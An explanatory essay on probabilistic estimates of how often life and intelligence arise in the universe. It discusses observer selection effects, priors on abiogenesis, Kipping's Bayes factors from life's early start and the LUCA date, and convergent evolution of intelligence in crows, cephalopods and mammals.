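A strand of 40 units would need about 10^39 stars to form. If life requires a strand that long, the chance p that life arises on a habitable planet is about 5 × 10^-39, and we should not expect to find any other life in the observable universe. This value of p comes from a simple chemical model rather than a thought experiment.

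The model could easily be wrong. Totani puts the uncertainty in the number of chances per star at more than ten orders of magnitude, though the number would have to be 17 orders of magnitude higher for the observable universe to produce a 40-unit strand. The way strands grow matters more. If a fifth of them survived each cycle and kept growing over five cycles, the observable universe would be large enough to produce a 42-unit strand. Totani also accepts that some unknown reaction might build long strands far more efficiently, in which case life could be common. The calculation shows that chance alone would be enough to start life in a large universe, but it is not evidence that life began that way.

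Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, had gone further, suggesting that life might have started with a system that could already copy genes and translate them into proteins, which is far more complicated than one strand. Koonin's reasoning was that everything physics allows happens somewhere in an infinite universe. Eric Bapteste, whose review appears with the paper, asked why both abilities had to arise together. If copying came first, translation might have evolved gradually by natural selection.

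Koonin agrees that finding a simpler route to life would refute the proposal. If life can arise by both an easy route and a hard one, nearly all of it will arise by the easy one, and observers should expect that they did too, however large the universe is.

### Lower bounds on the chance of life

The table lists all the lower bounds that Balbi and Lingam found for p, the chance that life arises on a habitable planet. Each bound is the value that p exceeds with 95% probability, and all three priors start at 10^-15.

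| Habitable planets in the Galaxy | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior | Prior uniform in 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before counting our existence | 0.049 | 5.4 × 10^-15 | 1.0 × 10^-15 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.015 | 5.1 × 10^-15 |
| 10,000 | 0.049 | 5.5 × 10^-5 | 3.6 × 10^-15 |
| 10 million | 0.049 | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 2.5 × 10^-15 |

The optimist and the pessimist hardly change their minds. The log-uniform bound stays close to one divided by the number of planets, so it falls as that number rises. Balbi and Lingam point out that, conversely, finding that habitable planets are very scarce would be a reason to think life arises easily on them.

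Their figures count only planets in our Galaxy, which seems too few. By Carter's reasoning we could have found ourselves in any galaxy, so N should include the planets in all of them. With 10^22 places and a log-uniform prior that starts at 10^-40, the bound would be about 7 × 10^-22. With 10^100 places it would be 10^-38, the same as before we took our existence into account. Balbi and Lingam say that changing the lowest value in the prior has virtually no effect on the log-uniform results, but this is true only while that value is well below 1/N.

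### Nearly everywhere or almost nowhere

A log-uniform prior puts plenty of probability on values near zero but very little on values near 1. The physicist Edwin Jaynes described a case in which both extremes seem likely. Someone has an unknown chemical and many beakers of water, and wonders how many of the beakers it will dissolve in. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if it were so close to the point of dissolving that tiny temperature differences between beakers decided the outcome.

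In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had proposed a prior that fits this case. If F is the fraction of successes, the *Haldane prior* has a density proportional to

1 / (F × (1 - F))

This is the same as a log-uniform prior for the odds of success, F/(1 - F). If the odds could be anything from 10^-20 to 10^20, F has a 45% chance of being above 99%, a 45% chance of being below 1%, and a 10% chance of being in between. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession (2023)* credits the same 1932 paper with the first concrete alternative to Laplace's rule of succession, which many scholars thought gave too little weight to general laws.

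With this prior, one fair success would raise the chance that F is above 99% from 45% to 90%. Jaynes thought a single beaker would nearly settle the matter. Kipping and Lewis (2024) reply in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* that this inference would not work for our own case because of the selection effect that Carter described.

They use the Haldane prior to argue that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) are unlikely to succeed. Imagine a great many sites, such as planets, each of which either has a technological civilisation or is empty. Civilisations appear at empty sites at a certain rate and die out at occupied ones at another. Let R be the birth rate divided by the death rate. Once births and deaths balance, the fraction of sites occupied is

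F = R / (1 + R)

About 94% of sites are occupied if R is 15, and about one in a million are if R is one in a million. F is the fraction of sites occupied at any one time, whereas p is the chance that a place ever produces an intelligent species. Rearranging the formula gives R = F/(1 - F), so a log-uniform prior for R is a Haldane prior for F.

Kipping and Lewis rule out an F close to 1 because we see no other civilisations and Earth had none for nearly all its history. Recent surveys have covered 1,000 to 10,000 stars, so they had a good chance of success only if F was well above one in 10,000. An optimist therefore needs R to be between about 10^-4 and 1. Kipping and Lewis regard this as fine-tuning, since R could be 10^-30 or far less as far as anyone knows.

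### How fine is the tuning?

The argument is much stronger against a middling *fraction* of occupied sites than against a middling *number* of civilisations. A thousand civilisations among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars would give an F of 10^-8. Near zero, the Haldane prior is almost the same as a log-uniform one, so an F of around 10^-8 is no more contrived than one of around 10^-30. If R has a log-uniform prior from 10^-40 to 1, there is a 28% chance that it is above 10^-11, the value at which we expect one civilisation in the Galaxy.

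Kipping and Lewis would answer that R has no known lower limit. If it were 10^-30, searching every star in the Galaxy instead of 10,000 of them would multiply the chance of success by ten million, but only to 10^-19. They are right that R could be this small. But the further down the prior extends, the less probability is left for values that would give us neighbours, so someone who extends it far enough will be almost certain, before looking at any evidence, that we have none. In a finite universe, our existence would set a lower limit on R. Kipping and Lewis reject a limit based on the observable universe because the whole universe appears to be much larger, so their pessimism depends on cosmology as well as on the prior.

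The comparison with beakers is also doubtful. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, held that people with the same information should assign the same prior, but he supposed that the beakers were nearly identical, and we know that planets are not. This matters because a wide range of conditions is more likely than a narrow one to include the point at which failure turns into success. Kipping and Lewis think it makes no difference, since there is no reason why the range on planets should happen to include that point. But suppose the critical value of some condition could be anywhere within 40 factors of ten. If planets varied across ten of those, there would be a 25% chance that some were on each side of it. Intermediate fractions are common enough in astronomy and are not considered fine-tuned. An example is Frank and Sullivan's average of 0.2 habitable-zone planets per star.

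A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) objected that the answer depends on how we describe the planets. Nearly all "Earth-like" planets will have life if we define the term strictly enough, but very few will if we define it loosely. Jaynes's beakers were already a defined group, whereas astronomers have to decide which planets to group together.

The formula also assumes that the births and deaths of civilisations have had time to balance. They might not have if a civilisation were now spreading through the Galaxy. But Kipping and Lewis note that even slow probes would fill the Galaxy in less than about a billion years, so it would be a coincidence for us to live during that period. They take more seriously the idea that civilisations are rare but expand quickly, so that most of space is full and we had to arise in a part they had not yet reached. In a later paper,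 Kipping accepts that the fine-tuning argument does not directly apply to a universe where full occupation would leave no observers.

The argument allows simple life to be common. Microbes could live on nearly every Earth-like planet without our having noticed, so Kipping and Lewis consider a universe full of life to be as compatible with observation as one almost empty of it.

### Why best guesses mislead

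People often use the Drake equation by multiplying together a best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use an example to show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the chance of intelligence arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the chance of having none is about 4 × 10^-44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

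The average expected number is 100 whether the factors are fixed or vary. When they vary, a few combinations in which nearly all of them are high pull the average up. A typical combination gives an expected number of about 6, and many give far less than 1. Multiplying best guesses treats every factor as if it were known exactly.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same for the Drake equation. They gave every factor except the one for life a log-uniform distribution.

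| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed in the Galaxy per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those planets where life arises | see below |
| Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

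They used a *log-normal* distribution for the average number of times life would arise on a habitable planet during the planet's lifetime, which means the logarithm of that number follows a bell curve. The median is 1, and one standard deviation is a factor of 10^50.

Sandberg and colleagues estimate a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, but a median of 0.32. They find a 52% chance that the number is below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, and a 38% chance that it is below 10^-10, which would leave us alone in the observable universe. These figures do not yet take into account our failure to find anyone else. When the researchers instead drew each factor at random from published estimates, the two chances were 30% and 10%, so the disagreements among scientists are enough by themselves to make it unsurprising if the Galaxy is empty apart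 from us.

### The prior for the origin of life

The 38% figure comes mostly from the distribution for life. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, there is still a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues justify such a wide distribution partly by using protein folding as an example. A protein of moderate size would take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to fold if it moved between shapes at random. Real proteins fold quickly because they evolved to do so, but nothing had evolved before life began.

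Fodor, in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, objects that this way of modeling the factor is unusual and lacks a clear justification. Random folding is a poor guide to the origin of life if early chemistry had catalysts that sped up the important reactions. When Fodor instead gave the fraction of habitable planets with life a log-uniform distribution between 0.01 and 1, and adjusted some of the other factors, the chance that we are alone fell to 6% for the Galaxy and practically zero for the observable universe.

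That range is no easier to defend, because a prior that stops at one in a hundred rules out a rare origin of life from the outset. Fodor's criticism does show, though, that the result comes from a judgement about chemistry and does not follow automatically from treating the factors as uncertain.

Fodor also complains that multiplying many fractions is biased towards tiny results. A reader replied that multiplying probabilities is not biased, which is correct if every step is necessary. But if life could begin in several different ways, discovering another way should raise the estimated probability that it begins, even if it also makes scientists less sure of that estimate.

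Reducing the standard deviation from 50 factors of ten to 10 would lower the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to about 10%. Baak and Snoek got 26% when they rebuilt the model, which is roughly what we would expect if they had read the 50 as powers of e, or only about 22 factors of ten. With the original standard deviation, there is only about a 2% chance that life arises on between 1% and 99% of habitable planets, so the distribution is much like a Haldane prior.

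Sandberg and colleagues also do not account for the fact that we exist. If the observable universe is all there is, accounting for our existence makes it unlikely that we are alone there, as Baak and Snoek found. If the universe is as large as Totani expects, our existence barely lowers the 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, since even an origin of life with odds of one in 10^80 would have happened somewhere.

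## What the early start of life adds

Carter reasoned that life's existence on Earth is weak evidence about how easily life begins, since every observer finds life on their own planet. The date life began may be stronger evidence, because it can differ between observers. Some could discover that life began soon after their planet had oceans, and others that it took two billion years. The probability of each date depends on how easily life begins.

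Life seems to have started soon after Earth became habitable. Zircon crystals indicate that there was liquid water on the surface about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, and less certain signs of life date back more than 4 billion years.

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common?*, explain the inference with a lottery. A group of gamblers buy a ticket every day, and all of them have won at least once within twelve days. One of them, picked at random, won within the first three. If the daily chance of winning is 30%, about 67% of the group will have won that early. If it is one in a million, only 25% will have, because a very rare win is equally likely to fall on any of the twelve days. The early win therefore favours the easier lottery by 2.7 to 1, even though the group includes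 only winners.

A stricter rule for joining the group weakens this evidence. If members had to win within four days, the two figures would be 86% and 75%. If they had to win within three, both would be 100%, and the early win would provide no evidence.

A strict rule of this kind may apply to planets. Suppose intelligence always takes 4 billion years to evolve after life begins, and a planet stays habitable for 5.3 billion. Intelligence can then evolve only on planets where life begins in the first 1.3 billion years. Even if life is extraordinarily rare, it will have begun within the first 0.7 billion years on 54% of those planets, and within the first 0.2 billion on 15%.

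Lineweaver and Davis reply that a late start would only have delayed us. If life had begun a billion years later, we would be here a billion years later. That is true only if Earth would still be habitable then. Estimates of how much longer it will stay habitable range from about 0.9 to 1.9 billion years, so a billion-year delay might have been too long.

### How the prior produced a confident answer

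Lineweaver and Davis estimated that life took at most 600 million years to begin once huge impacts had stopped sterilising Earth. They assumed that life could have taken twice as long to begin and still left time for humans to evolve. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that the chance of life beginning within about a billion years on a planet like Earth is above 13%.

Most of the 13% bound comes from the prior, which is uniform over the chance that life begins in a single period of 600 million years. This prior already makes it 95% certain that the chance is above 5%, and so that the chance of at least one success in two such periods is above 1 - 0.95², or 9.75%. The early start of life only raised that bound to 13%. Under these assumptions, the date could not have favoured the hypothesis that life begins easily over the hypothesis that it begins extremely rarely by more than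 2 to 1.

Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, identified the prior as the problem. A uniform prior almost ignores possibilities such as one in a million, so Brewer preferred a log-uniform prior for the average wait, τ, before life begins. If life is known to have begun before the present, the likelihood of its having begun at time t is

(1/τ) × e^(-t/τ) / (1 - e^(-A/τ))

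where A is the time from when Earth became suitable for life until now. Brewer set t at 0.25 billion years and A at 4.3 billion. The likelihood is then highest when the average wait is about 0.25 billion years. As the average wait gets longer, the likelihood falls, but it levels off at 1/A instead of continuing towards zero. As with any hard step, making life rarer still doesn't change when it tends to begin on the planets that have it.

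With Brewer's figures, the best-fitting wait for life to begin is only about 6.3 times better supported than an arbitrarily long one. Life could have begun only once in the history of the universe, and we would have to be "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" to see such an early start. The data also cannot set a lower bound on how common life is. The likelihood levels off at long waits, and unless the prior sets a longest possible wait, that flat part goes on forever and the probabilities cannot add up to 1.

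Spiegel and Turner independently reached the same conclusion, and allowed for the time intelligence needs to evolve. In their model, the date of life's origin can favour the view that life starts quickly over the view that it starts very rarely, but only by a limited factor. The upper limit is the time within which life had to begin for us to be here, divided by the time within which it did begin.

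| Case | Life began within (billion years) | Life had to begin within (billion years) | Largest possible Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |

Nobody has evidence for the last case, in which life began within 10 million years. Even in the optimistic case, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Someone whose prior is uniform in the yearly chance of life beginning ends up almost certain that life begins quickly, while someone whose prior is uniform in the average wait ends up almost certain that it does not. Both were already almost certain before seeing the date.

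With a log-uniform prior, life's early start does change the estimate. When Spiegel and Turner let the average wait for life range from a million to a trillion years, the early start lowered the chance that this average exceeds a billion years from 50% to 12%. When they extended the range to waits so long that life would begin only about once in the observable universe, the same evidence lowered that chance from 88% to nearly 40%.

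### Comparing fast and slow origins

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to avoid the argument about priors by directly comparing two extreme hypotheses, one that life usually begins much faster than it seems to have begun here and the other that it usually takes far longer. Spiegel and Turner had tried several fixed values for the time intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping treated this time as unknown and assumed that intelligence, like life, has a constant chance of arising each year. Our intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve, which rules out the hypothesis that intelligence usually evolves very fast. That leaves a comparison between life starting quickly and life starting slowly, with intelligence evolving slowly in both cases.

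Let T be the time Earth stays habitable, and t the time from the first oceans to the oldest evidence of life. If life and intelligence are both slow to arise, all pairs of waiting times that add up to less than T are about equally probable. On a graph with one wait on each axis, these pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2. Life began at some unknown moment in the first t years, so the wait for intelligence is also uncertain by t, and the pairs that fit the evidence fill a small square inside the triangle, with an area of t². The likelihood is the square's share of the triangle, 2t²/T².

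If life is fast and only intelligence is slow, the wait for intelligence could be anything up to T. The evidence confines it to a range of width t, so the likelihood is t/T. Dividing this by the likelihood for slow life gives

Bayes factor = (t/T) / (2t²/T²) = T / (2t)

In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) applies this formula with T = 5.304 billion years, of which 4.404 billion have passed. If life started within 0.7 billion years, the Bayes factor is 5.304 / 1.4, or 3.8. The table gives the results for each kind of evidence in the two papers.

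| Oldest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Odds for fast over slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils from Western Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered structures from Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon, which may not be from life | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated date of the last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

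The 4.2-billion-year date is the first to take the Bayes factor above 10, the usual mark for strong evidence. The uncertainty in the date gives the factor a range of 9.9 to 18.4. Changing T makes little difference. If Earth has another 1.8 billion years, the factor is 15, and no value of T brings it below 11. Kipping also considers a lost civilisation 350 million years ago, which would mean that intelligence took less time to evolve, and gets a factor of at least 10.4.

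A factor of 13 would take someone from even odds to a 93% chance that life begins quickly. Someone who had been 99% sure that it begins slowly should still be 88% sure. The factor is the same whether the slow alternative is an average wait of a trillion years or 10^100 years, because the likelihood is flat for waits that long. For any t above zero, the date can disfavour extremely rare life only by a limited factor.

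Kipping calls these figures minimum odds because the Bayes factor would be higher if intelligence usually evolved faster. But they are a minimum only if intelligence arises through a single process with a constant chance of occurring. If it takes several hard steps, the same calculation gives T/(nt), where n is the total number of hard steps, including the origin of life. The odds of 13 to 1 then fall to 8.7 to 1 with three steps, 5.2 to 1 with five and 2.6 to 1 with ten.

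Flambaum had raised this objection to Lineweaver and Davis in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth..."*. If the evolution of humans required about ten crucial steps and the origin of life was the first, we should expect life to have started early, even if the chance of it starting at all was arbitrarily small.

Life might also be able to begin only on a young planet. Lineweaver and Davis mention that the heat and chemistry of large impacts may have helped life start, in which case it would begin early wherever it began at all. If the conditions life needed to start lasted half a billion years, Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 would fall to about 2.3 to 1. Kipping answers that life itself caused much of the change in Earth's environment, so a lifeless planet would have stayed suitable for longer. That is a good answer for the rise of oxygen, but life did not cause the impacts to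 stop.

### How firm is the date?

The *last universal common ancestor*, or LUCA, is the organism or population from which all known living things descend. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, dated it with a *molecular clock*, a method that uses the genetic differences between two lineages to estimate how long ago they separated. The method uses fossils and chemical traces of known age to estimate how fast those differences accumulate.

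The oldest point in a family tree is usually the hardest to date. Moody and colleagues therefore used genes that had duplicated before LUCA, so that LUCA carried two copies of each. Every later split between lineages then appears twice in the gene tree, once for each copy, and both appearances must have the same date, which gives the clock more information for dating the tree. They estimate that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion from one version of the clock and 4.18 to 4.33 billion from another. Their widest range is 3.94 to 4.52 billion, and its youngest date would cut Kipping's odds to 5.7 to 1.

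The clock needs an upper limit on LUCA's age. Moody and colleagues used the collision that formed the Moon, about 4.51 billion years ago, because it would have sterilised the Earth. Some earlier studies used a later limit, assuming that life could not have survived a heavy bombardment between 3.9 and 3.7 billion years ago. Moody and colleagues reject that limit because the evidence for the bombardment comes from the Moon, and other researchers have questioned how intense it was and even whether it happened.

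They also estimate that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria. If so, life had already been evolving for some time and must have begun even sooner after the first oceans formed. Quanta Magazine reports that some experts doubt the date because they think a few hundred million years is too short a time for something so complex to evolve. The date should most change the views of people who believe early evolution was slow, but it is least persuasive to them because that belief gives them a reason to distrust the molecular clock.

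Kipping warns that the estimate is recent and may not survive scrutiny. It has had support so far, but no decisive test. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, repeats the range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion years in a review of the geological evidence, while urging researchers to allow for non-biological influences. The 2025 study *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* uses the date to calibrate its own clock, so it assumes the date is correct.

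*Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* (Boden, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an even earlier date, between 4.38 and 4.39 billion years ago. In Kipping's formula, this would give odds of more than 100 to 1. But the analysis assumed that life could be no older than the first evidence of liquid water, 4.40 billion years ago. The estimate is so close to that limit that it may reflect the limit more than the genetic data, so it would be a mistake to treat 100 to 1 as a measurement. The estimate does agree with Moody and colleagues that LUCA is very old.

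### Several likelihoods for the same data

Brewer's likelihood divides by the chance that life begins before the *present*, whereas Kipping's model requires life and intelligence to arise before Earth stops being *habitable*. They look like rival answers to the same question. Brewer and colleagues show that a simplified form of Kipping's likelihood is compatible with Brewer's, because the two use different parts of the same evidence. Their own method, full indexical conditioning, gives a likelihood that is the product of three factors:

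- someone exists: 1 - e^(-NT/τ)
- life on our planet began before now: (1 - e^(-A/τ)) / (1 - e^(-T/τ))
- it began at time t: (1/τ) × e^(-t/τ) / (1 - e^(-A/τ))

The last factor is Brewer's original likelihood, which is right for someone who has already taken the planet's present age into account and has only just learned when life began. Multiplying the last two factors cancels the term containing A and gives the simplified form of Kipping's likelihood, which is right for someone who learns both dates at once. Including the first factor also accounts for the existence of observers.

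Brewer and colleagues illustrate this with t = 0.5, A = 4.5 and T = 10 billion years. With those figures, the date of life's origin favours the best-fitting wait over an extremely long one by 3.3 to 1. Including the present date as well raises the ratio to 7.4 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios would count the date of life's origin twice, because the second already includes it.

The first factor lowers the likelihood only if life is so rare that there would probably be none anywhere. With 10^22 suitable planets, that means an average wait of about 10^32 years or more for life to start on a planet. For average waits between about 100 billion and 10^32 years, a range of some twenty factors of ten, the combined likelihood is almost constant.

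This version leaves out the selection effect that troubled the earlier researchers. It assumes that every planet with life has the same number of observers, however late life began there, which Brewer and colleagues admit may be unrealistic. If planets where life starts late run out of time and produce fewer observers, an early start is less surprising and the evidence is weaker. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the likelihood never levels off, because rarer life means fewer observers.

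### From Earth to other planets

Kipping stresses that the 13 to 1 odds do not show that life is common, since environments like the early Earth could be extremely rare even if life begins easily in them. Lineweaver and Davis assumed a group of planets with roughly the same chance of life as Earth. They thought it plausible that this group is large, because Earth does not seem unusual in its temperature, water or basic chemistry. But if the origin of life is very sensitive to some unknown detail, the group might contain only near-copies of Earth.

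Spiegel and Turner add that if life begins more easily on some planets than on others, observers are more likely to live on those planets. A rate of life's origin inferred from Earth's history would then be too high for the average rocky planet.

The early start also gives no information about how often life leads to intelligence. Kipping (2020) estimated odds of only about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely arise again if Earth's history were repeated. Lineweaver and Davis saw no conflict between their conclusion and Carter's, since life could be common and intelligence rare.

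## Whether intelligence evolved more than once on Earth

Other branches of Earth's tree of life provide better evidence of how often life leads to intelligence than the dates of evolutionary events do. Our own ancestors had to become clever for us to exist, but octopuses and crows did not have to. We could be asking the same question on a planet where neither was clever, so our existence does not determine what we find in those animals.

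Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, use the example of echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by sound. Suppose echolocation evolves either on every planet with observers like us or on only 1% of them, and the two possibilities seem equally likely. Observers can evolve without echolocation, so finding it on Earth favours the first possibility by 100 to 1. But if intelligence depends on a trait, as it presumably does on nerve cells, every observer will find that trait on its own planet. By Carter's reasoning, the trait's presence on Earth then favours neither possibility.

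If nearly all other lineages did not evolve intelligence, that is some evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, because our existence did not obviously require them to remain unintelligent.

### Simpson and Mayr against Sagan

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson took the pessimistic side in his 1964 essay "The Non-prevalence of Humanoids". An essay published by Counterbalance reports that he and Ernst Mayr independently concluded that we are extremely unlikely ever to converse with extraterrestrials.

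When Mayr debated Carl Sagan in 1995, he argued from the number of lineages that had not evolved high intelligence. Animals branched into 60 to 80 phyla, the broadest groups in animal classification, and he thought only the chordates had produced genuine intelligence. Within that phylum, only the vertebrates had done so, and within the vertebrates only the mammals, and then only the primates, one of some 24 mammal orders. Eyes, by contrast, had evolved scores of times. Mayr suggested that high intelligence had not because either natural selection does not favour it or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire, since brains use so much energy.

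Sagan argued that intelligence is usually an advantage, and he thought fossils showed it increasing in animals over time. Mayr objected that bacteria, fungi and plants had done very well without it. In their published exchange, Sagan replied that bacteria are our ancestors, so they did evolve intelligence, along with every other form of life. This is a poor reply, because the line from bacteria to humans is the only one that had to produce intelligence for anyone to be having the debate.

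Mayr's list of failures is weaker evidence than its length suggests, however. Fungi have no nerves or muscles and were never serious candidates for intelligence, so counting a million species of them adds little to counting one. Animals that already had sizeable brains are a fairer test, and the number of successes among them depends on how much intelligence we require. Mayr granted some intelligence to ravens, parrots, porpoises and monkeys, and "doubtfully" to cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish. He counted only one success because he required enough intelligence to found a civilisation.

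### Replaying the tape of life

The pessimists' best-known thought experiment comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017) describes it as imagining that we go back to the distant past and let evolution run again. Gould thought small differences along the way would lead to a different living world. He called the course of evolution "utterly unpredictable and quite unrepeatable", in a passage quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*. Biologists call this dependence on the accidents of history *contingency*.

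Gould's main example was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of fossils about 508 million years old. Many of its animals look like nothing alive today, and he doubted that an observer at the time would have predicted the vertebrates' success. Such early outcomes plausibly last because a change to the first stages of an embryo's development disrupts everything that follows, so a lineage that has evolved a complicated body on one basic plan can hardly switch to another. A later accident, an asteroid impact, killed most of the dinosaurs and left room for mammals.

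Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, came to the opposite view. He stressed *convergence*, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, and argued that the same few solutions to the problems of survival evolve repeatedly. He called his 2003 book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. The subtitle's two claims are compatible, because something like us could be almost inevitable once a planet has the right start, while such starts could be very rare.

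Longrich (2019), in *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life*, accepts many of the examples of convergence. Australia's extinct thylacine had a pouch like a kangaroo's but looked like a wolf, and eyes evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods, octopuses, worms and jellyfish. But all these animals belong to one group, which already had muscles, guts and a nervous system, and that group evolved only once. Longrich points out that there were marsupial wolves and moles but "no marsupial humans", and thinks that people who look only for convergence will find it everywhere and miss the traits that never recurred.

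To show how quickly the odds against intelligence could grow, Longrich supposes that it requires seven unlikely innovations. If each has a 10% chance, one habitable planet in 10 million would produce intelligence, or about 6,000 of the 60 billion habitable-zone planets in our Galaxy. If each has a 1% chance, only one in 100 trillion would, and we should expect to be alone in the Galaxy, though the observable universe would still have about 40 million intelligent species. These percentages are only illustrations. Longrich thinks the real ones are low because each innovation happened only once, so the argument depends on how reliably we can tell whether an innovation happened more than once.

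### Vermeij's count

In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that seem to have happened once with 55 that happened more than once, according to Erwin's *Was the Ediacaran–Cambrian Radiation a unique evolutionary event?* (2015). UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* lists the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language among the apparently unique ones.

Vermeij found that unique innovations were significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago. Difficulty alone would not obviously explain this, and he suspected that evidence of the other cases had disappeared over time. He also looked at groups that had independently evolved the same trait fairly recently, such as the labral tooth, a spike on the shell that some marine snails use to attack prey. Mills and colleagues report that 50% to 75% of those groups with a fossil record had five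 species or fewer. Groups that small could easily die out and leave no trace, so a trait that evolved ten times a billion years ago might look today as if it had evolved once.

Vermeij's result weakens the inference that an innovation was improbable because it happened only once, but lost fossils may not fully explain the pattern. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* describes a later study in which Vermeij and Tracy Thomson catalogued 96 novel traits of molluscs. Forty-six appeared in the first 96 million years of the group's history and 50 in the next 444 million, so the rate fell from about one every 2 million years to one every 9 million. Vermeij takes this to mean that evolution becomes more repetitive over time. If so, some of the ancient innovations on his earlier list may really have been unique.

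Missing fossils are also a poor explanation for the apparent uniqueness of human language, the case that matters most here. Vermeij thinks language is so useful that it would evolve again, but it is so recent that we would probably know of another species that had it, unless that species was a close relative such as the Neanderthals.

### What convergence can and cannot show

The philosopher Rachell Powell examines the dispute in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Powell accepts that convergence avoids the selection effect, because observers need not come from a world where minds evolved more than once. But she argues that whether a repetition counts against Gould depends on why it happened.

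Shulman and Bostrom point out that the eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which their common ancestor already had. These eyes evolved separately, but from some of the same parts. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites evidence that the more distantly related species are, the less likely they are to adapt through the same genetic changes. Life on another planet would presumably not be related to us at all. Repeated evolution among close relatives is therefore weak evidence about other planets, and repeated evolution among very distant relatives that started from different materials is much better evidence.

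Powell also warns against assuming that an animal's traits must occur together. Octopuses show that a clever animal doesn't need a backbone, but they give no reason to expect clever animals elsewhere to have tentacles, as the octopus-like aliens do in the film *Arrival*. Powell thinks bodies depend heavily on historical accidents but minds may be more predictable. In her view, brains evolved independently in arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods. She is especially impressed by bees, which can learn the idea of "same" or "different" from shapes and then apply it to smells.

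### Clever birds, mammals and cephalopods

The table lists the animals that people most often cite as separate cases of complex cognition.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Reported abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | using tools, judging numbers, recognising themselves in mirrors |
| Crows and ravens | about 320 million years ago | making tools, planning ahead, deceiving rivals about hidden food |
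| Octopuses and cuttlefish | over 550 million years ago | using tools, remembering where and how they learned something |

Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which cuttlefish learned that the same signal meant different things in different settings. Researchers later presented the signal in identical form, so the animals could choose correctly only by remembering where they had learned each meaning. Cuttlefish do this without a hippocampus, the part of the brain that mammals use for such memories. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a simple nervous system, so neither lineage can have inherited its intelligence from that ancestor.

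Birds are a harder case because their ancestors and ours already had a vertebrate brain when the two lineages separated. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) reports that crows and parrots, whose brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams, match the cognitive abilities of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. But a bird's forebrain has no neocortex, the layered sheet responsible for much of this cognition in mammals. Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined how the two kinds of forebrain develop. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) presented them as evidence of separate origins.

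*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compares chicks, geckos and mice. All three have a circuit in which some neurons receive signals from the senses, others combine them and others send the result to the rest of the brain. The researchers injected chick embryos at three stages of development with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, to see when each part of the circuit formed. The receiving neurons form first in one major chick circuit, whereas in mice other neurons form before them and the combining neurons form last. The chick and mouse circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic brain. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately. One of the researchers, Marco Grillo, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's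 *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025).

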